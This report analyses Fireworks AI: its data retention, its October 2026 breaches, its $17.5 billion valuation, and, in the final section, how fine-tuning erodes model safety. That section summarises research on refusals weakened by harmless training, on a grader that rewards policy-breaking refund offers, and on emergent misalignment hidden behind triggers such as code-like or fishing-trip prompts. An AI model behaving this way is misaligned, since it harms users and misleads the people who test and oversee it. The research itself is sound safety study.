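| Responses API, default setting | The whole conversation | Up to 30 days |
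| Managed Training | Dataset | Until the customer deletes it |
| Managed Training | Checkpoints and logs | 30 days |
| Training API | Checkpoints and logs | 30 days |

Customers can ask Fireworks to delete checkpoints and logs sooner. Fireworks promises never to use customers' training data for its own models or for models it shares with others.

With the Training API, the retailer keeps its dataset and sends Fireworks small batches of tokens. This avoids leaving a complete file on Fireworks's servers, but it doesn't hide the content, because anyone with the model's published vocabulary can turn tokens back into text. Fireworks acknowledges this, telling customers that "Those tokens are your data", and protects the data by discarding each batch after using it.

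### The break-ins of October 2026

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, as summarized in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, which test a model, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored so the jobs could connect to other services.

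In that bulletin, published on October 9, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests. An intruder had already read some of Uber's data on October 7, using credentials that Uber had given to a supplier. The supplier told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut the connection. Uber traces the incident to Fireworks, David reports. The data, which included drivers' licence details, was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts didn't go off because the credentials were valid. Fireworks's statement may therefore have been accurate about its own systems, but it gave customers little idea of what else the stolen keys could be used to access.

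In the second break-in, hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines on October 23. The next day they used it to reach Fireworks's development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and saw no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after October 25, according to a Chinese report on Fireworks AI's later update. The hackers reached tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Стартап Fireworks AI, який підтримує Nvidia, зламали вдруге за кілька тижнів* (2026).

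Fireworks publicly disclosed the second break-in on November 9, in an update that also expanded its account of the first. The hackers obtained data including invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They reached keys, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited number of accounts. Fireworks doesn't store card numbers, and it had found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked. It had hired Unit 42, the investigations team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and was still investigating. By mid-November it hadn't explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

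Fireworks blamed a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. The victim is billed for what the thieves' customers use. Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, Greig reports. If the hackers wanted access to resell, they may have been after computing power and taken customers' data because they could reach it. Customers would still be at risk, since the thieves could sell the data too.

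On November 2, more than a week after the second break-in, Fireworks told Notion that hackers had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Four days later, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says the final dataset included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most had no label showing who had written them. Notion had used Fireworks to classify these chats for a feature that shows companies how they use AI. Large classification jobs often need a stored dataset, so a promise not to retain ordinary prompts would not have protected the transcripts.

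Notion and Cursor both left Fireworks quickly, which is good evidence that customers can move. Notion disconnected its systems within a day of the first warning and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later, though it had to switch off the affected feature. Cursor moved all its live traffic elsewhere. But Cursor now belongs to a company with its own AI models and data centers, and the retailer would have a harder time finding a new host overnight.

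Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, tightening access and moving Fireworks Lab's training jobs to a more isolated environment. It also suspended self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs and for training from stored data. That may be why Fireworks had stopped accepting new managed training jobs by late November, since those jobs normally start with an upload. The suspension of downloads is also a reason for the retailer to keep its own copy of every dataset.

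Before the break-ins, Fireworks AI advertised three ISO certificates, covering security, privacy and AI management, and a SOC 2 Type II audit of its controls. Such audits check that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but they can't guarantee that nobody will steal a valid key.

### What stolen data and weights reveal

Stolen training data can do immediate harm. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how a hacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from shared storage. The records, mostly from 2025, came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their sessions. A few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove.

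The hacker used those credentials to get into business software that Cursor relied on, and found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On October 29, the hacker used one of the newly found credentials to place a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers add-ons to Cursor's users. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it. The attack started with leaked session records from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had allowed training. The retailer's archive could cause similar trouble if shoppers had typed passwords into the chat or staff had pasted in the login for a refund system.

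Weights are harder to read but still useful to a thief. Anyone who stole the retailer's adapter could add it to the public base model and have a working copy of the assistant. A competitor would benefit from the retailer's training for free. A fraudster could secretly test thousands of invented complaints on the copy to learn which ones earn a refund without a person checking.

A thief can also use the weights to look for personal details. Suppose the thief suspects that a certain sentence, with a shopper's name and address, was in the training data. The thief measures how likely the sentence is under the tuned model and under the public base model:

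difference = log p(sentence | tuned model) − log p(sentence | base model)

Training on a sentence usually makes it more likely, so a large difference suggests that the sentence was in the training data. If the sentence has 20 tokens and training raised the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.4, the difference is 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. A large difference isn't proof, because training on the retailer's style makes other sentences in that style more likely too. The thief would have to compare the sentence's difference with those of similar sentences that couldn't have been in the archive.

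Staff replies are more vulnerable to this test than shoppers' messages, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce only the replies. But those replies often repeat a shopper's address or order number.

The weights taken from Fireworks were incomplete, which could mean that training hadn't finished or that parts of the files were missing. A checkpoint from late in training may work almost as well as the final model, but a file missing many of its matrices might be useless.

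The hackers also reached the names, descriptions and creation dates of items in customers' accounts. A competitor who saw a model called "refund-fraud-detector", created last week, would know what the retailer was working on, and could estimate how much the retailer used AI from its invoices. If a model or dataset is stolen, the retailer can't recall it, though it can replace a stolen key in minutes.

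### Running the model in the customer's own cloud

The retailer could run its assistant on chips it rents in its own cloud account. The weights and shoppers' messages would then stay on systems it controls. Someone who broke into Fireworks would find neither, as long as the retailer had deleted its training files there.

Keeping data in the customer's own storage protects it from a breach at a supplier only if the supplier has no credentials to reach it. Uber's data was in an environment Uber had built, and Cursor's was in storage Cursor ran, but both intruders got in with credentials meant for a supplier. Fireworks can train on data that stays in the customer's own storage. It says it normally connects with short-lived tokens that work only for that customer's account, so there is no permanent key to steal. A thief who took over the system that requests those tokens could still read the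 data for as long as the customer allowed access. Customers who store data with Fireworks can hold the encryption key and use it to cut off access, but until they do, the data is exposed to the same kind of theft.

The retailer can reduce the damage by giving Fireworks access to one dataset at a time, accepting connections only from expected network addresses, and withdrawing access when the job ends. Cursor might have lost much less if it had removed its 2025 records from the shared storage after finishing with them.

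Running its own system would also make the retailer responsible for installing security updates and watching for intruders, and a small team may do that worse than Fireworks. Running one H100 all year would cost about $30,000 at Spheron's November price, more than ten times the cost of sending the same requests to GLM 5.3 Flash on Fireworks's shared service. For routine parcel questions, the retailer might be better off staying with a host and sending it less personal data. A hospital or a bank has more reason to pay for the extra control.

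### Closed labs hold customers' data too

Renting a closed model carries this risk too, because the lab receives shoppers' messages and order records. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says Google won't train on customers' data without permission, but may log prompts to detect abuse. Customers who want Google to keep nothing have to take specific steps.

The labs also have suppliers. In November 2025, hackers used a fraudulent text message to break into Mixpanel, which OpenAI relied on to study how developers used its programming interface. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reported that the break-in exposed account information. OpenAI said no account credentials or tokens were affected, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

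A company that only prompts a closed model has less to lose, because it has no tuned weights and doesn't have to upload an archive of training examples. If it fine-tunes the model through the lab, it has to give the lab the same kind of archive that Fireworks's customers upload. A retailer that uses its own model for routine questions and a rented one for difficult cases has to trust both suppliers with shoppers' messages.

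## Is Fireworks worth $17.5 billion?

The July price was high, but not unusual for 2026. Investors paid 17.5 times Fireworks's annualized revenue. That multiple was lower than Baseten's in June and much higher than Together AI's in July. The price makes sense if Fireworks can grow by roughly 35–55% a year for the next five years and keep its margins. Since then, Cursor, once its largest known customer, has moved its live traffic elsewhere. Fireworks hasn't published a newer revenue figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the move reduced its revenue.

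### The revenue record

As a private company, Fireworks doesn't publish accounts. It discloses annualized run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a year. A company that bills $83 million in one month has a run rate of about $1 billion, even if it billed far less in every earlier month.

Lin Qiao told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that Fireworks' annual recurring revenue had reached $280 million, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, give $250 million for the same month. They also report that Qiao announced on X in late May that the company had passed $800 million. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI also estimates $800 million for May, possibly based on her post.

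| Date | Annualized revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $280 million | Qiao |
| End of 2025 | about $305 million | Sacra's estimate |
| May 2026 | more than $800 million | Qiao; Sacra's estimate is $800 million |
| July 2026 | more than $1 billion | Fireworks's funding announcement |

On these figures, revenue grew by about 4% a month at the end of 2025 and by more than 20% a month between January and late May. Sacra's December figure is an estimate, so the actual acceleration may have been smaller. But daily traffic also rose sharply that spring, when many companies were looking for cheaper models.

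In July, Fireworks AI described its revenue as "up 5x year-over-year from its last funding round", which mixes two periods, because the last round was less than nine months earlier. Growth since that round is about 3.6-fold, from $280 million to $1 billion, or fourfold from the lower figure of $250 million. Fivefold growth requires a starting point of about $200 million, which Fireworks would have had around the middle of 2025. Quartz interpreted the claim as growth over a full year. The unclear wording doesn't exaggerate how fast the company is growing, because growing 3.6-fold in under nine months is faster than growing fivefold in twelve.

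### What the price assumes

Investors valued Fireworks at about 14 times its annualized revenue in October 2025 and 17.5 times in July. At October's multiple, it would have been worth $14.3 billion in July, so most of the rise in its valuation came from higher revenue and the rest from the higher multiple.

Fireworks' revenue over the previous year was much lower than its run rate. If revenue rose smoothly between the known figures, starting from $200 million in July 2025, the company took in roughly $450 million over the following twelve months. The valuation was nearly 40 times that amount.

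Fireworks also keeps less of its revenue than most software companies. Its gross margin was 50% in July 2025, according to Contrary Research's profile of Fireworks AI, while Sacra says subscription software companies typically have margins above 70%. At a 50% margin, $1 billion of revenue leaves $500 million of gross profit after the direct cost of serving customers, and $17.5 billion is 35 times that. The multiple would be 29 if Fireworks has since reached the 60% margin it hoped for at the time, or 44 if falling token prices have pushed the margin down to 40%.

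Gross profit also has to pay for staff. If Fireworks reached the 600 employees Qiao wanted by the end of 2026, at an average of $400,000 each, they would cost $240 million a year, nearly half of July's annualized gross profit.

An investor who wants a return of 20% a year needs Fireworks to be worth $43.5 billion after five years. By then its growth will probably have slowed, and buyers will pay a lower multiple of revenue. At 10 times revenue, Fireworks would need $4.4 billion in annual revenue, which means growing 34% a year. At 5 times revenue, it would need $8.7 billion, or growth of 54% a year. Later funding rounds would raise these targets by reducing each investor's share. Fireworks has recently grown much faster than either rate, but few companies keep that up for five years.

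### Seven cents per million tokens

In October 2025, Fireworks had $280 million of revenue and processed 10 trillion tokens a day, earning 7.7 cents per million tokens. By July, it earned 6.8 cents. Traffic quadrupled over that period while the average price fell by only about a ninth, so the revenue growth came from volume.

The average is low even compared with Fireworks's list prices. The retailer's support requests would cost about 11 cents per million tokens on GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the cheapest models on the list. The cost per token falls further when an agent rereads its own history. A step with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new ones and 500 of output costs 3.3 cents per million tokens on GLM 5.3 Flash, 29 cents on the full GLM 5.3 and 40 cents on Kimi K3. If all of Fireworks's traffic were such steps on the two GLM models, at most about one token in seven could come from the larger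 model for the average to be this low. This split is only a rough guide because the prices are from November and the revenue is from July.

Dedicated chips could also help explain the low average, because customers pay for them by the hour, however many tokens the chips process. At July's price of $7.00 an hour, an H100 that handled 28,000 tokens a second would bring in 7 cents per million tokens. It might reach that speed when running a small model on mostly long prompts. Large customers probably also pay less than list price, since Sacra notes that they negotiate their own rates for reserved capacity.

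At 40 trillion tokens a day, cutting the average price by one cent per million tokens would cost Fireworks $146 million a year in revenue. If its own costs didn't fall too, its annual gross profit would drop from $500 million to $354 million.

### Why investors were willing to pay

Investors' main argument is growth. In May, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures told Renbarger and Weber that "the revenue momentum for all of these companies is hard to deny," referring to companies that run models for others. Menlo invested in Fireworks that summer. Customers pay by usage, so revenue rises without another sale when a customer's product becomes popular, and it can fall just as quickly when usage drops.

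Fireworks also doesn't need to guess which lab will make the best open model. When a new DeepSeek model displaces an older Llama model, customers can switch without leaving Fireworks. Sacra considers this neutrality central to the business, as long as Fireworks supports new models on the day they come out.

If more customers train their own models, Fireworks could earn money from training, serving and later retraining them. Those customers might also be slower to leave, because they would have to retest their models on another host. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) argues that this makes revenue from tuned models more valuable than revenue from general ones, where any host can win a customer by charging less.

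One skeptical investor told Renbarger and Weber that venture capitalists were "just doing a revenue multiple and are assuming the margin doesn't matter".

### The loss of Cursor

Fireworks once relied on Cursor for about half of its revenue, which was a risk even before SpaceX moved to buy Cursor. Elon Musk's SpaceX then disclosed that it was working with Cursor and might buy it for $60 billion, according to Peers in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*. The Information reported in an August 10 headline that SpaceX was nearing the purchase. Later that month, it ran stories about Musk's first address to Cursor, so the deal had probably closed by then.

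Under its new owner, Cursor had less reason to pay an outside host, and the October break-ins gave it a reason to leave Fireworks. Cursor could move quickly partly because it was already familiar with other hosts. Sacra lists it as a Together AI customer, and *Baseten vs Fireworks AI*, an online comparison, lists it as a Baseten customer.

Fireworks hasn't published Cursor's share of the July figure. The table shows why it matters.

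| Cursor's share of July revenue | Annualized revenue without Cursor | $17.5 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 million | 19 |
| 25% | $750 million | 23 |
| 50% | $500 million | 35 |

If the share is 10%, less than a month of growth at the pace of early 2026 would make up the loss. If it is 50%, the July investors would have paid twice the multiple they thought. Qiao says the customer base is now broader, which makes a share well below half more likely.

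### Paying for chips that sit idle

Fireworks rents its computing capacity, so it can expand without buying data centers. But as Nexithon Technologies points out, Fireworks has to pay for the capacity it has committed to whether or not customers use it. Losing a big customer can therefore reduce gross profit by a larger percentage than that customer's share of revenue.

Suppose Fireworks spends $500 million a year on serving customers, of which $400 million is for chips under fixed contracts and $100 million varies with use. If customers who bring in a quarter of its revenue leave, revenue falls from $1 billion to $750 million, but costs fall only to $475 million. Gross profit drops by 45%, from $500 million to $275 million, and the margin falls from 50% to 37%. If Fireworks loses half its revenue instead, gross profit falls to $50 million.

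Deposits on chip contracts help explain why Fireworks raises so much money even though it owns few machines. Tuhin Srivastava, Baseten's chief executive, said that getting Nvidia's GB200 now takes a three-to-five-year commitment, with 20–30% of the total cost paid in advance, according to Podcast Digest's *Baseten CEO Tuhin Srivastava on Custom Models, and Building the Inference Cloud*. A four-year contract worth $100 million a year would therefore require $80–120 million upfront. If Fireworks spent all of its $1.505 billion on such deposits, it could commit to between $5 billion and $7.5 billion of capacity.

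A long contract is also a bet on chip prices. Nexithon cites a forecast that a used H100 will sell for 11–19% of its original list price by 2027. Fireworks wouldn't suffer that loss directly, because its suppliers own the chips. But if rents also fell, a rival that signed later would pay less than Fireworks for the same hardware.

So far, demand has mostly protected the hosts. Srivastava said the price of an H100 was still rising four and a half years after its launch, and that Baseten kept its chips busy about 95% of the time. Fireworks could resell capacity that Cursor no longer needs, and it already offers spare capacity at a discount. It can also pass on some of the risk by signing customers to long contracts of their own. This works best if the two sets of contracts end at about the same time, but Fireworks hasn't disclosed their lengths.

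Renbarger and Weber are also concerned that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing with Fireworks for chips. In a shortage, Fireworks might have plenty of customers but too little capacity to serve them. According to Contrary Research, renting too little capacity makes the service slow or unreliable, and renting too much lowers the margin.

### Free software and customers who can leave

Fireworks's margin depends on getting more work out of a rented chip than others can, and free serving programs make that harder. In January 2026, the creators of the two leading programs, vLLM and SGLang, set up companies and raised $150 million and $100 million respectively, according to *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026), a report for the investment firm Activant Capital. From interviews with people in the industry, Vickery and Sarracino estimate that custom software like Fireworks's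 has an advantage of about 10% for unmodified models. They say the advantage is considerably larger for fine-tuned ones.

Much of that advantage comes from kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each calculation. Nvidia writes its own and gives them away. On the H100, the best independent kernel for one important calculation reached 60% of the chip's theoretical speed, while Nvidia's reached 32%. On the newer Blackwell chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, and Nvidia soon closed the gap by adopting the same methods. AI may also learn to write good kernels. Vickery and Sarracino think independent hosts might have only 18 to 24 months before that happens, and AI has improved quickly at programming since they wrote in August.

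Baseten's success makes this risk look less serious. It runs vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's software instead of writing its own serving engine, and competes on reliability and adding capacity when traffic rises. Investors still gave it a higher multiple than Fireworks. A host can apparently do well without better software, but if so, Fireworks's engineering earns it less of a premium.

Vickery and Sarracino expect fine-tuning to replace speed as the reason customers stay. They write that Fireworks doesn't let customers export their weights, and that tuned weights run best on the software that produced them. But customers can export adapters, and the quick departures of Notion and Cursor in the autumn suggest that the performance advantage doesn't do much to stop customers from leaving.

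Fireworks tells customers that owning a model frees them from dependence on a vendor, but its investors benefit if those customers find it hard to leave. The easier it is to leave, the more Fireworks has to rely on price and service to keep them. Baseten advertises portable weights as part of its product, which will make it difficult for Fireworks to make leaving harder.

### Clouds that are both partners and rivals

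Microsoft has sold Fireworks's service through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, since March 2026. Vickery and Sarracino regard this as strong evidence of Fireworks's technical lead, because Microsoft could afford to build its own version. Microsoft launched the service before it met the company's usual commitments on keeping European data in Europe, and without approval for US government or payment-card work. Vickery and Sarracino take the early launch as a sign of how much Microsoft wanted Fireworks's performance. The early launch may be weaker evidence than they think, since the service was a preview and companies often release previews before completing such approvals.

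The arrangement gives Fireworks access to companies that already buy from Microsoft, but Microsoft keeps the relationship with the customer. If the retailer bought its assistant this way, its contract would be with Microsoft, which would also hold its tuned weights. If Microsoft's own software caught up, Microsoft could replace Fireworks without asking the retailer to change supplier. Vickery and Sarracino conclude that Fireworks "mortgaged" its advantage.

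They contrast this with Databricks, a data company that also sold through Microsoft's cloud but kept control of the catalog where customers manage their data. Databricks has since been valued at $134 billion, about 25 times its annualized revenue, while growing by more than 65% a year. Fireworks would need a similar hold on its customers, perhaps through the tools they use to test, store and update their models.

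Amazon is in a similar position to Microsoft. Its partnership with Fireworks pays for customers' trials, but its Bedrock service also runs customized open models. Many companies would rather add a service to an existing Amazon contract than vet a new supplier. Contrary Research thinks these buyers may choose a cloud company's service even where Fireworks performs better, leaving Fireworks with the most demanding work.

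The partnerships are still better for Fireworks than competing with the clouds for every customer. A large company that wouldn't sign with a startup may try Fireworks through Microsoft, and Fireworks can also sell to companies directly. Their effect on the valuation depends on how much revenue comes through partners and what share the partners keep, but Fireworks has disclosed neither figure.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

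Nvidia owns part of Fireworks and makes most of the chips that Fireworks rents. Suppose Nvidia invested $100 million, Fireworks spent $60 million of it renting servers, and the servers' owners spent half of that on new Nvidia chips. Nvidia would get $30 million back as sales and still own its shares in Fireworks. Critics call this circular financing because the supplier's money funds some of the demand for its products. If the supplier stopped investing, that part of its sales would disappear.

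Fireworks probably relies little on Nvidia's money to rent Nvidia's chips. In July, its customers were paying about $1 billion a year, twice the estimated cost of serving them, so it didn't need Nvidia's investment to rent the chips it was already using. But investors' money pays for new capacity before customers do. Nvidia was one of 17 investors in the July round, and Fireworks didn't disclose how much each contributed.

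A broader fall in AI investment would be more dangerous. Some of Fireworks's customers are startups that pay their bills with venture capital. If that money became scarce, they might use fewer tokens just as Fireworks found it harder to raise money for its own commitments.

Nvidia's interests also don't fully match Fireworks's. Nvidia has backed several competing hosts, and *Baseten vs Fireworks AI* says Nvidia invested $150 million in one of them, Baseten. It gains when any of these hosts rents more of its chips. Sacra reports that Nvidia has also bought Lepton, which ran models for customers, and opened a marketplace for rented chips. That makes Nvidia a competitor too, and Fireworks can't count on favorable treatment when chips are scarce. AMD, another chipmaker, has invested in Fireworks and may eventually give it an alternative.

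### How rivals compare

Investors raised their valuations of most companies like Fireworks several times in 2026. Baseten's valuation rose from $5 billion early in the year to $13 billion in June, and Bloomberg reported in the autumn that Sands Capital would lead a new $2 billion round at up to $30 billion. *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) describes two share prices, and investors who buy at the lower one would value Baseten at less than the headline figure.

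Modal, which runs models and provides secure places for AI agents to execute code, was valued at $4.65 billion in May. By October it was closing a $750 million round at $15.75 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies, citing TechCrunch. Fal, which specializes in image, video and audio models, announced on November 3 that it had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Nvidia at a $16 billion valuation, twice its valuation seven months earlier (Rojas, 2026, *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B*).

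The table uses the valuation closest in time to a known revenue figure.

| Company | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | $13 billion (June) | $600 million (May) | 22 | Up to $30 billion, planned |
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion (July) | $1 billion (July) | 17.5 | $30–40 billion, early talks |
| Modal | $4.65 billion (May) | $300 million (May) | 16 | $15.75 billion (October) |
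| Together AI | $8.3 billion (July) | $1.2 billion (July) | 7 | – |

Fal isn't in the table because its last known revenue figure is too old. Sacra's *Fal.ai at $95M/year growing 4,650% YoY* estimated its annual revenue at $95 million in July 2025, when investors valued the company at about five times that.

Fireworks looks reasonably priced next to Baseten and Modal, but expensive next to Together AI. At Together AI's multiple, Fireworks would have been worth about $7 billion in July. The two companies host many of the same models at the same prices, and Together AI had more revenue. Together AI may be valued lower because it also rents out whole clusters of chips, which probably leaves a smaller margin than running models. Fireworks may also have been growing faster. If neither explanation holds, investors either overpaid for Fireworks or underpaid for Together AI.

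Baseten's multiple supports Fireworks' valuation less than it seems to, because the same few investors follow all these companies and use one company's round to judge the price of the next. Their valuations can rise together without anyone learning more about future profits. Baseten also says that 95% of its tokens come from custom models, the same share Fireworks claims, so it is harder to argue that Fireworks deserves a premium for specialization.

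### The talks at $30–40 billion

On October 21, Business Insider reported that Fireworks was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $30–40 billion, 71–129% above its July valuation. People familiar with the talks said the valuation could change, and 智东西 noted that Fireworks declined to comment. Fireworks had not announced a new round by early December.

At $40 billion, investors would pay 40 times July's run rate. To keep the July multiple of 17.5, Fireworks would need annualized revenue of $1.7 billion for a $30 billion valuation and $2.3 billion for $40 billion. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its revenue grew about 16% a month. At that pace, it would have passed $1.7 billion in early November and would pass $2.3 billion in early January, so the asking price mostly depended on that growth continuing.

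Fireworks's traffic figures are unclear, so they give only a rough idea of whether it did. If Lambert is right that the total is well above 100 trillion tokens a day, and Fireworks still earned 7 cents per million, its run rate would be more than $2.5 billion, and $40 billion would be less than 16 times revenue. If the total was only 50 trillion, the run rate would be about $1.25 billion, and $40 billion would be 32 times revenue.

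The report of the talks also came two days before the second break-in and several weeks before Fireworks disclosed it. Investors who were considering $30 billion in mid-October couldn't have allowed for the break-in or the loss of Cursor's traffic. They can now ask Fireworks for its revenue since October, Cursor's share of revenue before the move, and the length of its chip contracts. Those figures would be better evidence of its value than another company's funding round.

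## What happens to AI safety when many companies train their own models?

A company that moves from a rented model to its own takes over most of the safety work the lab used to do. The company's training can also undo safety work already in the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 100 harmless examples, and its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%. Gentler training does much less damage, and a few examples of refusals can repair most of it, but someone has to check for it. The law rarely requires this, because the main rules for AI developers exempt almost every company that only fine-tunes.

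### What the lab stops doing

A model's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, and that training is stored in the weights. A lab that runs its own model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and cut off customers. When the retailer downloads an open model, it gets the trained refusals but not these other protections.

| Task | Rented closed model | Owned model on Fireworks |
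|---|---|---|
| Testing refusals | The lab | The maker for the base model, the retailer for the trained one |
| Filtering requests and answers | The lab | Nobody, unless the retailer adds a filter |
| Watching for misuse | The lab, using any prompts it logs | Mainly the retailer |
| Withdrawing a faulty model | The lab, for every customer at once | The retailer, for its own copy |

Fireworks applies no guardrails to language models by default, according to Fireworks AI's *Model security*, but its terms prohibit some content. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy* counts similar clauses at 286 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Fireworks normally keeps no prompts or answers, which protects shoppers' messages but also prevents it from searching past traffic for customers who break its terms. It can close an account, but it can't recall weights that the customer has downloaded.

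The retailer already had to do some of this work when it rented a model. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit their use and whether a person should review them. Customers must also warn their own users that factual statements may be wrong. After training its own model, the retailer also has to test whether the model still refuses what it refused before.

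The makers of open models offer little help with that. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose maker has reported a pre-release test of how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Open models also refuse harmful requests unevenly before a company trains them further. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject of the request explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a company may not learn much about safety in its own field from an average score.

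### How harmless training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training examples were harmless. Later researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, each with 7–8 billion weights, on harmless general instructions and answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and used another model to judge the replies. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

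| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| LoRA adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| LoRA adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

If one in 10,000 of the retailer's requests is harmful in this way, that is about 730 a year. The original Llama model would answer about 45 of them unsafely. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, it would answer about 550 unsafely.

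Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the damage. In models trained on up to 10,000 additional refusals, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to between 60% and 86% after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Choosing the 100 examples that seemed least likely to interfere with refusals helped only somewhat, and Llama still gave unsafe answers more than half the time.

The fine-tuned models could still recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing still grew through the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned Llama model, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity at the start of an answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one removed 96.9% of the difference between the two. This fits earlier findings, summarized in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training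 mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so a small change there can do a lot of harm.

Models built for real use show a similar but less consistent pattern. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one medical model, UltraMedical, and worsened in three others.

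The best evidence on the other side comes from Canada's National Research Council. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four small models on subjects such as school mathematics and science. They chose tasks with checkable answers to judge training by how well each model learned its job, as a company would. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the training data and recovered later. By the end, both models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

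They also found that the automatic judge, a widely used safety classifier called Llama Guard, wrongly marked many single-letter replies to harmful requests as unsafe. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes gave such replies, so some of the reported damage from fine-tuning may be measurement error. That can't explain all of Guo and colleagues' results, since their models were trained on ordinary written answers.

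The training method may be the main reason the two sets of results differ. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only adapters, which did much less damage than full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' tests. Training an adapter on 100 examples made neither original model less safe, but it raised unsafe answers from 0% to 24.5% in one Llama version with extra safety training. After 5,000 examples, the original Llama's rate was 44.8%. A retailer that trains an adapter on a narrow job may lose little safety, but these two results are good reasons to test anyway.

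### Reinforcement training looks safer

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on five sets of harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3 points.

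Their explanation is that reinforcement training mostly changes how often a model uses kinds of answer it could already give. In their simplified model, training changes the share of each kind of answer, r, like this:

new share of r ∝ old share of r × exp(score of r / β)

As in DPO, the constant β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If safe and unsafe answers get the same average score, the model keeps producing them in the same proportions, so it gets better at its task without becoming less safe.

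The same formula shows how a badly chosen grader could cause harm. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's refund offers breaks the retailer's policy, and shoppers like those offers best. If the grader scores those offers 1 and all others 0, and β is 0.5, each policy-breaking offer gets a weight of e², or about 7.4, and their share of all offers rises from 10% to 45%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning, because Cho and colleagues tested only two supervised models, which other teams had built from different data. Most of the researchers worked for AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning.

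### Faults that ordinary tests miss

A company can detect weakened refusals by sending its model harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a less obvious problem, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

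Mixing in good examples can hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that looked like code, a model trained with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

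Training on recipes produced a similar result. One in five of the recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and all of those were fish dishes. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on good behavior afterwards didn't remove the problem either. A model that had learned from insecure code could still misbehave on code-like prompts after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples.

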